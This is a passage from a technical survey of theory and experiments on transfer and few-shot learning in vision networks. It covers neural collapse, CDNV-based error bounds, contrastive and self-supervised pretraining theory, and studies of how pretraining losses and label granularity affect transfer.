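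Yoo and colleagues then trained ordinary ResNets on cars, birds, online products and clothing. On classes absent from training, they measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in the embedding belonged to the same class. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on cars scored 27.0% on new car classes, against 17.5% after training on products. For clothing, the scores were 47.9% after training on clothing and 30.8% after training on products. Training on the matching domain gave better results in 29 of 32 comparisons. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, which scored 6.6% on new bird classes after training on birds and 9.8% after training on products.

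They also tested the prediction about new classes that share an old label. Removing such classes from the test raised the score by 2.3 points more, on average, than removing the same number at random. The difference was in the predicted direction in 83% of cases and ranged from −6.0 to +12.7 points.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ on how much extra images per source class help. In the bound of Galanti and colleagues, they cannot make up for having too few classes. In the task-diversity bounds, once the source tasks cover every needed direction, all their examples count together towards learning the embedding. Luo and colleagues found that few-shot error kept falling as a power of the number of source classes, while extra images per class soon stopped helping, which favours the bound of Galanti and colleagues. The result is still compatible with the task-diversity bounds,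 because a small random set of classes may not cover the directions that new classes need.

Adding unrelated source classes better distinguishes the two theories. The bound of Galanti and colleagues improves with every class drawn from the population and does not account for how closely a class resembles the target. In the model of Yoo and colleagues, classes whose β is orthogonal to the new inputs contribute nothing. Their experiments support this. Adding all of ImageNet to a specialised dataset worked no better than adding only the related ImageNet classes, while adding more classes from the same domain helped.

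Overlap models also predict that the error of a frozen embedding eventually stops falling as labels accumulate. But in tests by Luo and colleagues on other ImageNet classes and on line drawings, the error of a linear classifier kept falling with n. The networks in those tests must have retained much more than they needed for their source classes. This fits the partial amplification studied by Lauditi and colleagues better than the single surviving direction described by Tahir and colleagues.

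The theories conflict most sharply over neural collapse. With everything else fixed, tighter source classes always lower the bound of Galanti and colleagues. Yet a fully collapsed embedding of l source classes has only l − 1 directions left, and overlap models predict that this hurts any target task that needs another direction. Such an embedding is the classification counterpart of a network that keeps only β_s. The two predictions can both hold when the target classes come from the source population and l is large, but they are opposed for targets further away. Tahir and colleagues eliminated the harm in their nonlinear networks by tuning feature learning to an intermediate strength, so that pretraining changed the features without reducing them to those of the source task.

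## Theory of transfer after self-supervised pretraining

Cross-entropy training rewards a network for grouping images by class, whereas the SimCLR loss rewards it only for matching two altered copies of the same image. The SimCLR loss depends only on the embeddings and on which copies come from the same image, so swapping the embeddings of any two training images, copies included, leaves the total loss over the training set unchanged. A network that scattered cats and trucks at random could therefore reach the same loss as one that grouped them by kind, as long as no two images share an altered copy. To explain why classes end up linearly separable, a theory has to add an assumption about the images or the network.

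### Pairs from a hidden class

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, made an assumption about the images. Every image x comes from a hidden class, and its partner x⁺ is an independent draw from the same class. The image x⁻ that training pushes away comes from a class picked at random. The contrastive loss is then

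$$L_{\text{con}}=\mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^+)-f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\big),$$

where ℓ(v) is, for example, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − v).

This is already the loss of a linear classifier for two classes. Its weight vectors are the embeddings of single examples, f(x⁺) for one class and f(x⁻) for the other. Because ℓ is convex, replacing these single embeddings with the class averages cannot raise the expected loss. With probability q, both draws happen to come from the same class. The two averages then cancel, which leaves a loss of ℓ(0) = 1. If L_mean is the average loss of the class-average classifier on pairs of different classes, it follows that

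$$L_{\text{con}}\ \ge\ (1-q)\,L_{\text{mean}}+q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{\text{mean}}\ \le\ \frac{L_{\text{con}}-q}{1-q}.$$

With 100 equally common classes, q is 0.01, and a contrastive loss of 0.20 guarantees that L_mean is at most 0.19. Every misclassified image has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error on an average two-class task is also at most 19%. Training on a finite set of pairs adds a term to the bound that shrinks with the number of pairs and grows with the flexibility of the network.

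Negatives drawn from the same class as the anchor also set a lower bound on the contrastive loss. Arora and colleagues showed that a network can approach this bound only if the embeddings within each class vary little, and that adding more negatives can make the embedding worse.

The guarantee covers only tasks made from the hidden classes that generated the pretraining data. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for altered copies of an image. Two crops of one photograph share a cat, sofa and lighting, so they resemble each other far more than two random cat pictures do. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) argues that the assumption is plausible for finer hidden classes, such as one specific type of car. However, the guarantee covers less as the classes get finer. If every photograph is its own class, independence holds exactly, but the theorem then covers only the task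 of telling photographs apart.

### Images linked by shared copies

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen et al., 2021) drops the independence assumption. It uses a graph whose points are all the altered copies that any natural image could produce. The weight of the link between two copies is the probability that a random image produces both. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog almost never come from the same picture, so the weight of their link is essentially zero. Two pictures of French bulldogs can look very different and still be connected through a chain of other bulldog pictures, each similar enough to the next to share a copy.

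Spectral clustering, a classical method for finding groups in a graph, computes the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of link weights (rescaled so that well-connected points don't dominate) and uses each point's entries in those eigenvectors as its embedding. If the graph consists of several clusters with no links between them, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and occurs once per cluster, and its eigenvectors can be chosen so that each is nonzero on a single cluster. All points in a cluster then have embeddings that point in the same direction, so a linear probe can separate the clusters without error.

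Nobody can write down this matrix for all possible images, but HaoChen and colleagues proved that a network can find the same embedding by minimising

$$L(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big],$$

where x and x⁺ are two copies of one image and x⁻ is a copy of another. The result can differ from the eigenvector embedding by an invertible linear map and by the lengths of the vectors, neither of which changes what a linear probe can do. As in SimCLR, one term pulls matching copies together and the other pushes the rest apart. In linear-probe tests, networks trained with this loss matched or beat several standard methods.

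The guarantee depends on two properties of the graph. The first, α, is the error of the best classifier that predicts the class from a single altered copy. The second, ρ, measures how well connected each cluster is internally. In any split of the graph into more parts than it has clusters, at least one part has a share ρ or more of its link weight leading outside it. If the embedding has more than twice as many dimensions as the graph has clusters, the best linear probe has an error of at most order α/ρ². With α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Stronger alterations link more images and raise ρ, but they also raise α once they start to hide the class.

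A target class may be any union of clusters, so the same embedding can be used both to tell dogs from cats and to tell breeds apart. The swapping argument still applies to the training set, because two training images almost never share a copy. HaoChen and colleagues therefore use the graph of all possible images and assume that the network is too limited to treat every training image separately. In their analysis, this limit allows the network to learn the clusters from a finite set of unconnected images.

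The theorem gives more support to linear separability than to few-shot learning. The number of labelled examples it requires grows in proportion to the embedding dimension p, which must exceed twice the number of clusters. For an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, the theorem requires far more than five images per class.

### Contrastive loss and its supervised version

The denominator of the SimCLR loss contains copies of all the other images in the batch, including those of the same class. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare this with a supervised loss that leaves the same-class images out. If the pretraining images belong to l classes of equal size, those images make up only about 1/l of the denominator, so leaving them out changes little. At a temperature of 1,

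$$0\ \le\ L_{\text{con}}-L_{\text{sup}}\ \le\ \log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{l-1}\Big).$$

The factor e² appears because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no term in the denominator is more than e² times as large as another. The bound on the gap is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. The loss varies by at most 4 over all possible embeddings.

Luthra and colleagues also proved that if every embedding can move freely during training, the embeddings that minimise the supervised loss collapse as they do under cross-entropy, with each class at a single point and these points evenly spaced. One labelled image per class would then be enough to classify all the training images.

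The bound holds for every division of the images into l equal groups, so the contrastive loss would be just as close to the supervised loss for randomly shuffled labels. No embedding can collapse for all these groupings at once, so the small gap cannot explain why training clusters images into classes such as cats and trucks instead of arbitrary groups. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that two losses with similar values can have different minimisers.

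A ResNet-50 was trained with each loss and then classified test images from all the training classes, using 100 labelled images per class.

| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, nearest centre | 85.3 | 57.3 | 69.0 |
| Contrastive loss, linear probe | 86.3 | 61.7 | 72.9 |
| Supervised version, nearest centre | 95.7 | 70.8 | 79.8 |
| Supervised version, linear probe | 95.6 | 73.7 | 81.3 |

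The supervised version of the contrastive loss scores 8 to 14 points higher, even on the two datasets with 100 classes, where the two losses differ by at most 0.07. It also substantially lowers both kinds of class-distance normalized variance (CDNV), while the self-supervised loss mainly lowers the directional kind.

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights, with the same batches and augmentations, using a self-supervised contrastive loss for one and a supervised contrastive loss for the other. In one comparison, the weights had moved in nearly orthogonal directions, 85.7° apart, while the embeddings of a target class were only 27.8° apart. The two networks' embeddings agreed more closely when the data had more classes or the temperature was higher. The self-supervised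 embeddings were also more similar to those from the supervised contrastive loss than to those from cross-entropy.

The accompanying theorem bounds how far the two sets of pairwise similarities can drift apart, in a simplified model that updates the similarities directly. The bound contains the factor exp(S/(2τ²b)), where S is the sum of all step sizes, b the batch size and τ the temperature. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti call this growth negligible at typical batch sizes, but whether it is negligible also depends on the length of training. For τ = 0.5, a batch of 1,024 and 10,000 steps of size 1, the factor is about 300 million. The measurements are therefore much better evidence of agreement than the theorem.

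### The directional bound

None of these results gives a usable error bound when only a few labelled images are available. In their work on directional collapse, Luthra et al. (2026) take the embedding as given and bound the error of the nearest-centre rule on it.

Suppose first that the class centres μ_i and μ_j are known and lie a distance d apart. For an image x of class i, let X be the displacement of its embedding from μ_i along the decision axis, towards μ_j. Then

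$$\lVert f(x)-\mu_j\rVert^2-\lVert f(x)-\mu_i\rVert^2=d^2-2dX .$$

The other directions cancel out, and the rule makes a mistake when X reaches d/2. X has mean 0 and variance d²Ṽ, where Ṽ is the directional CDNV. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that a variable with mean 0 and variance s² reaches t by s²/(s² + t²), which gives

$$\Pr(\text{error})\ \le\ \frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V}\ \le\ 4\tilde V .$$

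The bound in the supervised theory also multiplies the ordinary CDNV by 4. In the earlier example with 256 dimensions and a CDNV of 4, this gives a useless bound of 16, while 4Ṽ is 0.0625.

A proof that uses only the variance cannot replace the constant 4 with a smaller one. In the same example, the centres are 4 apart and the variance along the axis is 0.25. Suppose one embedding in 17 lies 2 units along the axis, on the boundary, and the others lie 0.125 units in the opposite direction. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.25. If the embeddings on the boundary are misclassified, the error is 1/17, or 5.9%, which equals Cantelli's limit. Real embeddings are unlikely to be arranged like this. With a normal distribution of the same variance, the error is about 0.003%, so the best bound based only on the variance can still be about 2,000 times too high.

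When n images per class have to supply the centres, the bound gains further terms. For two classes with equal total variance and n of at least 10, it is

$$4\tilde V+\Big(\sqrt{E_1}+\sqrt{E_2}+\sqrt{E_3}\Big)^2,\qquad E_1=\frac{4V^2+V}{n},\quad E_2=\frac{V}{n},\quad E_3=\frac{\Theta+2(n-1)V^2}{n^3}.$$

Here V is the CDNV with the variances of both classes added. E₁ accounts for the chance alignment of a new image with the errors in the centres, E₂ accounts for the errors along the decision axis, and E₃ accounts for the squared errors. Θ grows when some embeddings lie very far from their centre. If the variances differ, another factor raises the bound for the more variable class. With k classes, the total bound is the sum of the bounds for the k − 1 wrong classes.

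In the example, V is 8 because it counts both classes. At n = 10 with a normal spread, Θ is about 32, so E₁ = 26.4, E₂ = 0.8 and E₃ = 1.2, and the bound is about 51. The true error is about 0.2% by the formula from the worked example. It would take about 870 images per class for the bound to fall below 50%, the error of guessing.

Most of the excess comes from one step in the proof. The noise in E₁ depends on the sum of the squared variances over all directions, which is 16 in the example. Luthra and colleagues replace this with the square of the total variance, which is 4,096. The two are equal only if all the variance lies in one direction, so the bound ignores the benefit of spreading it over 256 directions.

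The bound is tighter when the total variance is small. With V = 1, the added terms come to about 0.4 at 30 shots. Luthra and colleagues tested it on frozen pretrained encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and several self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet. They picked two miniImageNet classes at random, estimated the centres from n images per class and measured the error on test images, averaging over five repetitions. The bound fell below 50% at moderate n and followed the measured error closely, while their 2025 bound stayed above 50%. The networks trained on ImageNet had probably seen many of these images, without labels, during pretraining.

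### How much of a task an embedding captures

A bound for a given embedding doesn't explain why self-supervised training makes directional CDNV small for one task and large for another. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) connects self-supervised training to directional CDNV through a quantity called captured posterior energy, B.

For a task with two equally common classes, labelled Y = +1 and Y = −1, the best possible score for an image x is η(x) = E[Y | x]. This score is +1 or −1 if the image determines the label, and 0 if both labels are equally likely given the image. A linear probe can only form weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates. B is the average squared value of the weighted sum that comes closest to η. B is 0 if no weighted sum helps predict the label and 1 if one of them reproduces the label exactly. For an embedding centred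 on zero, B equals the R² of a linear regression of the label on the embedding, given unlimited data.

Directional CDNV can be computed from B alone if the embedding is whitened, meaning that a linear change of coordinates has made the coordinates uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let w = E[Y f(x)]. Since the classes are equally common and the overall mean is 0, their centres are w and −w. The squared length of w is B, so the squared distance between the centres is 4B.

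The total variance along any direction of a whitened embedding is 1. Along the decision axis, the two centres at √B and −√B account for B of it, which leaves an average of 1 − B within each class. Luthra and colleagues add up the variances of both classes, so

$$\tilde V=\frac{2(1-B)}{4B}=\frac{1-B}{2B}.$$

The value for one class is half of this, (1 − B)/(4B). Substituting it into Cantelli's bound 4Ṽ/(1 + 4Ṽ) gives 1 − B.

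If the whitened embedding has r dimensions, applying the same argument to all of them gives an ordinary CDNV of (r − B)/(2B). If the embedding captures the task perfectly (B = 1) and r = 100, the directional CDNV is zero but the ordinary CDNV is 49.5. The ordinary CDNV stays large because whitening forces the embedding to keep its variance in the other 99 directions.

### The features that training keeps

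Luthra and colleagues study a simplified training objective. Training maximises the average of f(x₁)·f(x₂) over pairs of altered copies x₁ and x₂ of one image, while keeping the embedding f whitened. For a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, this average is the correlation λ between the feature's values on the two copies. This correlation is also the share of the feature's variance that comes from differences between the original images, and the alterations cause the rest.

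Whitening prevents the network from using the same feature twice. The best embedding with r dimensions therefore consists of the r uncorrelated features with the largest λ, which are the ones the alterations disturb least. This selection does not depend on any later task. If the best score η is a sum of such features with coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on, then B is the sum of the squared coefficients of the r selected features.

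Many practical methods only penalise departures from whitening. In a simplified model of these methods, training selects the same features but stretches each by a factor of √(1 + λ/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty, so the most stable features contribute more to distances. Training also selects the same features in a simplified model of methods such as BYOL, which predict one copy's embedding from the other's. This may partly explain why such different methods showed the same collapse along decision axes, though neither model covers MAE, which reconstructs pixels.

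### The few-shot bound from captured energy

For a whitened embedding with r dimensions and n labelled images per class, Luthra and colleagues prove that the error of the nearest-centre rule is at most

$$1-B+\frac{r-B}{n}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+2nB}.$$

The first term is the Cantelli limit for known centres. The other terms come from estimating the centres, and the middle term grows with the number of dimensions. The table gives the results for a task with B = 0.8. The error estimates assume a normal spread within each class and use the variance formula from the earlier worked example.

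| B = 0.8 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound at 5 shots | 2.1 | 20 |
| Estimated error at 5 shots | 23% | 40% |
| Shots needed for a bound below 50% | 32 | 332 |
| Estimated error at that number of shots | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Estimated error with known centres | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A task is much harder to learn from five examples in a 100-dimensional embedding than in a 10-dimensional one, even when both capture it equally well. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so each additional direction adds as much noise to the estimated class centres as any other. Keeping more features makes more tasks linearly separable but raises the number of labelled images each task needs.

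### The test on face attributes

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Luthra and colleagues treated each attribute as a task and balanced its two classes. They trained two ResNet-50 encoders on the faces without labels, one with VICReg and one with W-MSE, which whitens the embeddings during training. They also used three encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

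B varied widely across the 40 attributes. The best-captured ones approached B = 1 with a moderate number of dimensions, but the average stayed lower. Trained encoders captured the attributes better than randomly initialised ones over a broad range of r. At a given r and number of shots, attributes with a higher B had a lower nearest-centre error, and the measured error never exceeded the bound.

They also estimated B on one half of the training photographs and directional CDNV on the other half. The values agreed with the formula over more than two orders of magnitude. Since the formula is exact for any whitened embedding, this mainly confirms that the estimates are stable across sets of photographs, not that training works as the theory describes.

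A better test of the training theory compares B for the full embedding with B for only its most stable directions, which Luthra and colleagues identified without labels from pairs of altered faces. For the ImageNet encoders, the two values typically differed by less than 0.05. This agreement is informative because the stable directions made up only 263 to 806 of the 1,280 or 2,048 dimensions. For the encoders trained on CelebA, close agreement was expected because the selected directions covered nearly everything in the embedding.

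For the attribute that separates men from women, Luthra and colleagues compared their bound with earlier ones on the W-MSE encoder.

| Bound on the error | 1 shot | 5 shots | 10 shots | 100 shots | 500 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary CDNV | 2,923 | 710 | 433 | 184 | 162 |
| 2025 directional bound | 138 | 32 | 21 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 2026 directional bound | 1,544 | 283 | 127 | 10 | 2.1 |
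| From captured energy | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The 2026 directional bound has a better leading term than its predecessor, but its added terms grow with the square of the CDNV, so it is worse here with 100 shots or fewer. Only the captured-energy bound is below 50%. Part of its advantage comes from the choice of embedding, since it applies to a whitened embedding with the best r for each number of shots, while the others apply to the full embedding scaled to length 1.

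The one-shot value also shows that this attribute is a favourable case. At n = 1 the middle term, r − B, is at least 1 unless r = 1, so the bound can be 0.49 only if the embedding has a single dimension. Solving for B gives about 0.81, which also reproduces the values at 5 and 10 shots. The encoder's most stable feature therefore nearly separates men from women on its own. For a task that needs several features, the one-shot bound is at least 50%.

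The theory covers new labels for the kind of images used in pretraining. It doesn't cover classes missing from those images, although the results for the ImageNet encoders suggest the stable features can remain useful on a different kind of photograph.

### Perpendicular decision axes

One embedding can support many tasks if their decision axes don't interfere. Luthra and colleagues proved that small directional CDNV makes the axes of independent tasks nearly perpendicular. Suppose one task is to recognise smiles and another is to recognise hats, and half of people wear hats whether or not they smile. If the two axes overlapped, putting on a hat would shift an embedding along the smile axis. This would add variance along that axis within the smiling class, which small directional CDNV rules out.

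Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances between the centres in the two tasks, and θ the angle between the axes. On average, a hat moves an embedding by d₂ cos θ along the smile axis. With hats on half the people, this adds a variance of (d₂ cos θ)²/4 within each class of the smile task. Its directional CDNV, Ṽ₁, has to be at least that variance divided by d₁², so

$$|\cos\theta|\ \le\ \frac{2d_1}{d_2}\sqrt{\tilde V_1}.$$

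With equal distances and Ṽ₁ = 1/64, the cosine is at most 0.25, so the axes are at least 75° apart. The generated images described earlier, whose colours and shapes were independent, showed this pattern.

Real attributes are rarely independent. For whitened embeddings, Luthra and colleagues extended the result to tasks whose labels have a correlation of ρ₁₂. If each image fully determines both labels, then

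$$|\cos\theta|\ \le\ \frac{|\rho_{12}|+\sqrt{(1-B_1)(1-B_2)}}{\sqrt{B_1B_2}}.$$

When both B's are 0.8, the limit is 0.25 for uncorrelated labels and 0.63 for a correlation of 0.3. When several tasks are well captured and uncorrelated, the centres of all their combinations form a box. Three attributes give eight corners, each about √B from the middle along each axis. In the CelebA experiment, Luthra and colleagues measured 1,646 sets of three attributes for each encoder. In sets with a higher average B, the centres were closer to the predicted corners and the axes overlapped less.

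### How alterations erase a task

Training keeps the features that the alterations leave intact, so the choice of alterations determines which tasks a model can later learn from a few labels. Luthra and colleagues give the example of changing the colours in photographs of faces, which may leave smiles easy to detect but make hair colour hard to recover.

Suppose that hair colour varies between people with variance 1 on a dark-to-light scale, and that the colour change adds a random shift with variance v to each copy. The correlation between two copies is then λ = 1/(1 + v), which is 0.91 for a mild change with v = 0.1 and 0.2 for a strong one with v = 4. Colour changes hardly affect smiles, but a crop may cut off the mouth, so suppose that smiling has λ = 0.8. Hair colour then ranks above smiling among the features to keep under the mild change, but far below it under the strong one. If r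 other features have λ above 0.2, the best r-dimensional embedding under the strong change drops hair colour. B for the hair-colour task then falls to about zero, and adding labelled images cannot raise it.

Strong alterations can also limit performance on a task, whichever features the network selects. If every training copy were in greyscale, red hair and brown hair of the same brightness would look the same in every copy. The best possible score η for telling them apart would then be close to zero, whatever the size of the embedding.

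Without colour augmentation, the network can learn the colour shortcut found in the SimCLR experiments. In the theory, the colour statistics that two crops of an image share are then among the most stable features, and they take up embedding dimensions that could have encoded object shape.

The CelebA experiment altered images less than the usual ImageNet recipe does. Each crop covered at least 20% of the picture instead of 8%, to preserve more of the face, and the hue shifts were half as strong. Both encoders trained on faces used these settings. The experiment shows that stable features carry much of the information about face attributes, but it does not test whether stronger colour changes would make hair colour unreadable.

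## Experiments that change the pretraining labels and loss

The measurements of class geometry could not show whether tight source classes help or harm transfer, because tightness, accuracy and training time all changed together. A more direct test changes only the loss or the labels, with the same network and images, and fits the same probe to each frozen embedding.

### Nine losses on ImageNet

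Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared ordinary cross-entropy with eight alternatives, training eight ResNet-50 networks with each on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Label smoothing, for example, moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Dropout sets random coordinates of the embedding to zero during training, and several other variants penalise or rescale the scores. Kornblith and colleagues then fitted penalised logistic regression to the frozen embeddings of eight other datasets. They used each dataset's training set, so these are not few-shot results.

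They measured how far the source classes had tightened with

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where the numerator is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between two images of the same class and the denominator is the average over all pairs. R² is 0 if images of one class are no closer together than any other images, and 1 under full collapse. For embeddings of length 1 and classes of equal size, 1 − R² is the share of the total variance that lies within classes. If the 1,000 class centres were evenly spaced, the R² of 0.349 for cross-entropy would correspond to a CDNV of about 0.93, and the 0.845 for squared error to about 0.09.

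| Pretraining loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | R² | Frozen, food | Frozen, cars | Frozen, pets | Fine-tuned, mean of 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid (a yes-or-no question per class) | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
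| Scores rescaled to fixed length | 77.8 | 0.517 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
| Extra penalty on final-layer weights | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine scores | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

All eight alternative losses separated the source classes more than cross-entropy did, and all but squared error beat it on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin. Yet cross-entropy gave the best frozen embedding, or tied for the best, on every transfer dataset except Pets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between R², the measure of class separation, and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

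The pets dataset is an exception, but it is consistent with the pattern because 25 of its 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet classifiers with new ones fitted on 40,000 held-out ImageNet images. The cross-entropy embeddings did worst in this test, and the more separated ones did much better. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that the separated embeddings had overfitted to the pretraining classes but not to the individual training images.

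Fine-tuning removed almost all of the difference in accuracy between the losses. Networks pretrained with squared error classified 15.3% of the cars correctly when frozen and 91.4% after fine-tuning, compared with 91.3% for fine-tuned cross-entropy networks. The choice of loss had noticeably changed the activations only in about the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes these layers a lot anyway.

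The nine losses differ in other ways besides how tightly they pack the classes, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine loss. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased R² from 0.236 to 0.770 and reduced accuracy on cars with frozen features from 62.9% to 25.7%. Between 0.05 and 0.08, accuracy on cars fell by 13 points while ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of 77.6%, so transfer can get worse without any gain in source accuracy.

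These results may not carry over to tasks with a handful of labels. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which regularisation that tightened the classes improved few-shot accuracy on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, and another in which a loss that loosened the classes also improved it. Tightening could help when labels are few because, as in the earlier worked example, the total spread of the embeddings adds noise to class centres estimated from a few images. Reducing that noise can then help accuracy more than the lost detail hurts it. With thousands of labelled images, the noise is already small, so only the lost detail matters.

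### Fine subclasses under coarse labels

Collapse should harm transfer most when the new classes are subdivisions of the old ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* describes the extreme case, in which a network learns to sort ten kinds of picture into two groups of five, animals and objects, and maps all pictures in a group to the same point. No classifier on this embedding can exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes, because it has to give the same answer for all five kinds in a group.

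Near-collapse, unlike complete collapse, can leave subclasses linearly separable. Suppose the centres of "animals" and "objects" are 10 units apart, and the only animals are cats and dogs, whose centres are 0.2 apart. Cats and dogs each have a standard deviation of 0.02 along the line joining their centres. Counting only variance along that line, "animals" has a variance of 0.1² + 0.02² = 0.0104, so its CDNV against "objects" is about 0.0001. By this measure the animals have collapsed, but the boundary midway between cats and dogs is still five standard deviations from each centre. If cats and dogs are each normally distributed, fewer than one animal in a million falls on the wrong side.

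| Distance between cats and dogs | Standard deviation | Error with known centres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.00003% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, cats and dogs share one embedding z, so w·z + b is the same for both whatever the weights. Separating the subclasses depends on the distance between them relative to their own spread, which a measure computed on the coarse classes does not capture. A penalised probe can still perform poorly in the first row. To change its score by one unit between the centres of cats and dogs, it needs a weight vector 50 times as long as it needs for animals and objects, which makes the penalty on squared weights 2,500 times as large.

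Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found this kind of hidden structure in real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until the usual measures showed neural collapse. They then split each merged class in two with an unsupervised clustering method and fitted a linear probe to the ten clusters, using the true labels only to match clusters to class names. The probe classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels. The substructure was still visible after 1,000 passes over the data.

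Similar subclasses were not separated as well. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official categories of CIFAR-100, each made of five related classes, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, as were crabs and lobsters. Buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the two-wheelers. Subclasses stayed much better separated when the classes were grouped into random sets of five. The subclass structure also depended on the network, appearing on CIFAR-10 with ResNet and DenseNet but not with VGG. The mixing of similar subclasses is unfavourable for few-shot transfer, since a user who needs finer classes usually needs to divide a natural category.

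Contrastive losses with labels have the same problem. The supervised contrastive loss treats all images of a class as matching copies and is minimized when each class collapses to a single point. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Balanced* that if all training images collapse, the error on subclasses approaches its maximum as the data grow. They count an answer as correct only if the right subclass gets a clearly higher probability than the wrong one, so a tie is an error. They then trained networks on coarse labels and fitted linear probes to the fine ones.

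| Fine-label accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 2 coarse classes | CIFAR-100, 20 coarse classes | TinyImageNet, 67 coarse classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive loss | 51.8 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| Self-supervised contrastive loss | 77.6 | 60.5 | 44.9 |
| Both losses | 77.6 | 55.7 | 46.1 |
| Supervised loss plus a term that spreads each class | 77.1 | 58.7 | 45.8 |
| The same plus an autoencoder | 79.1 | 65.0 | 49.6 |

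Ignoring the labels gains 26 points when there are two coarse classes, but only one point when there are 67. This fits the source-class-count experiment, in which networks pretrained on few source classes transferred worst. Even the lowest CIFAR-10 score, 51.8%, is far above the 20% maximum under full collapse.

Spreading out the images of a class is not enough to recover its subclasses. The swapping argument made earlier for the SimCLR loss also applies within each class, so cats and dogs in the same class could be spread widely and still be thoroughly mixed. Chen and colleagues used two methods to help subclasses group together. The first, data augmentation, ties each image to its altered copies, and removing it lowered performance by 35.4 points. The second is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They attached its compressed vector to the embedding.

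*Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) posed the few-shot version of this task, in which a network is pretrained with only coarse labels and then has to learn their subclasses from a few examples. Its method uses a supervised loss to separate the coarse classes and a self-supervised loss within each one. These losses pull embeddings in conflicting directions, so the method makes the losses act in different planes, which improved accuracy significantly.

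*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) reports that pretraining on the most specific labels of ImageNet-21k transferred better to the 1,000-class ImageNet than pretraining on any coarser level. In its theoretical model, a network trained on coarse labels learns only the features that are common across a class, while one trained on fine labels also learns rarer features, which help on images where the common ones are weak or missing. In experiments on photographs of plants and animals, fine labels helped only when the label hierarchy was meaningful and the pretraining labels aligned with the target labels.

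Training on fine labels does not always improve accuracy on a coarse task. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), networks learned to sort clothing images into two broad classes, each with four subclasses. Training on the eight subclasses gave better accuracy on the broad task when the dataset was small or the network was large. Training on the two broad labels worked better with more data or a smaller network. The tests did not involve new classes, so they are not evidence against fine labels for transfer.

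### Collapse on source classes and on target classes

*Limitations of Neural Collapse*, by Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, treats collapse as a fact about optimisation on the training images, with no clear link to performance on new ones. When the researchers increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test images' embeddings clustered more tightly and the training images' embeddings less tightly. The paper also argues that unseen images cannot, in practice, collapse fully onto the correct points. If they did so for every size of training set, a network trained on ten images would already yield the best possible classifier.

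Their transfer experiment merged eight CIFAR-10 classes into two labels, animals and objects. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on these labels, saved copies at several stages, and then continued training each copy on the eight original classes, using 10,000 other images. The more collapsed copies ended with lower accuracy. A small network trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits showed the same trend when they retrained it on all ten digits.

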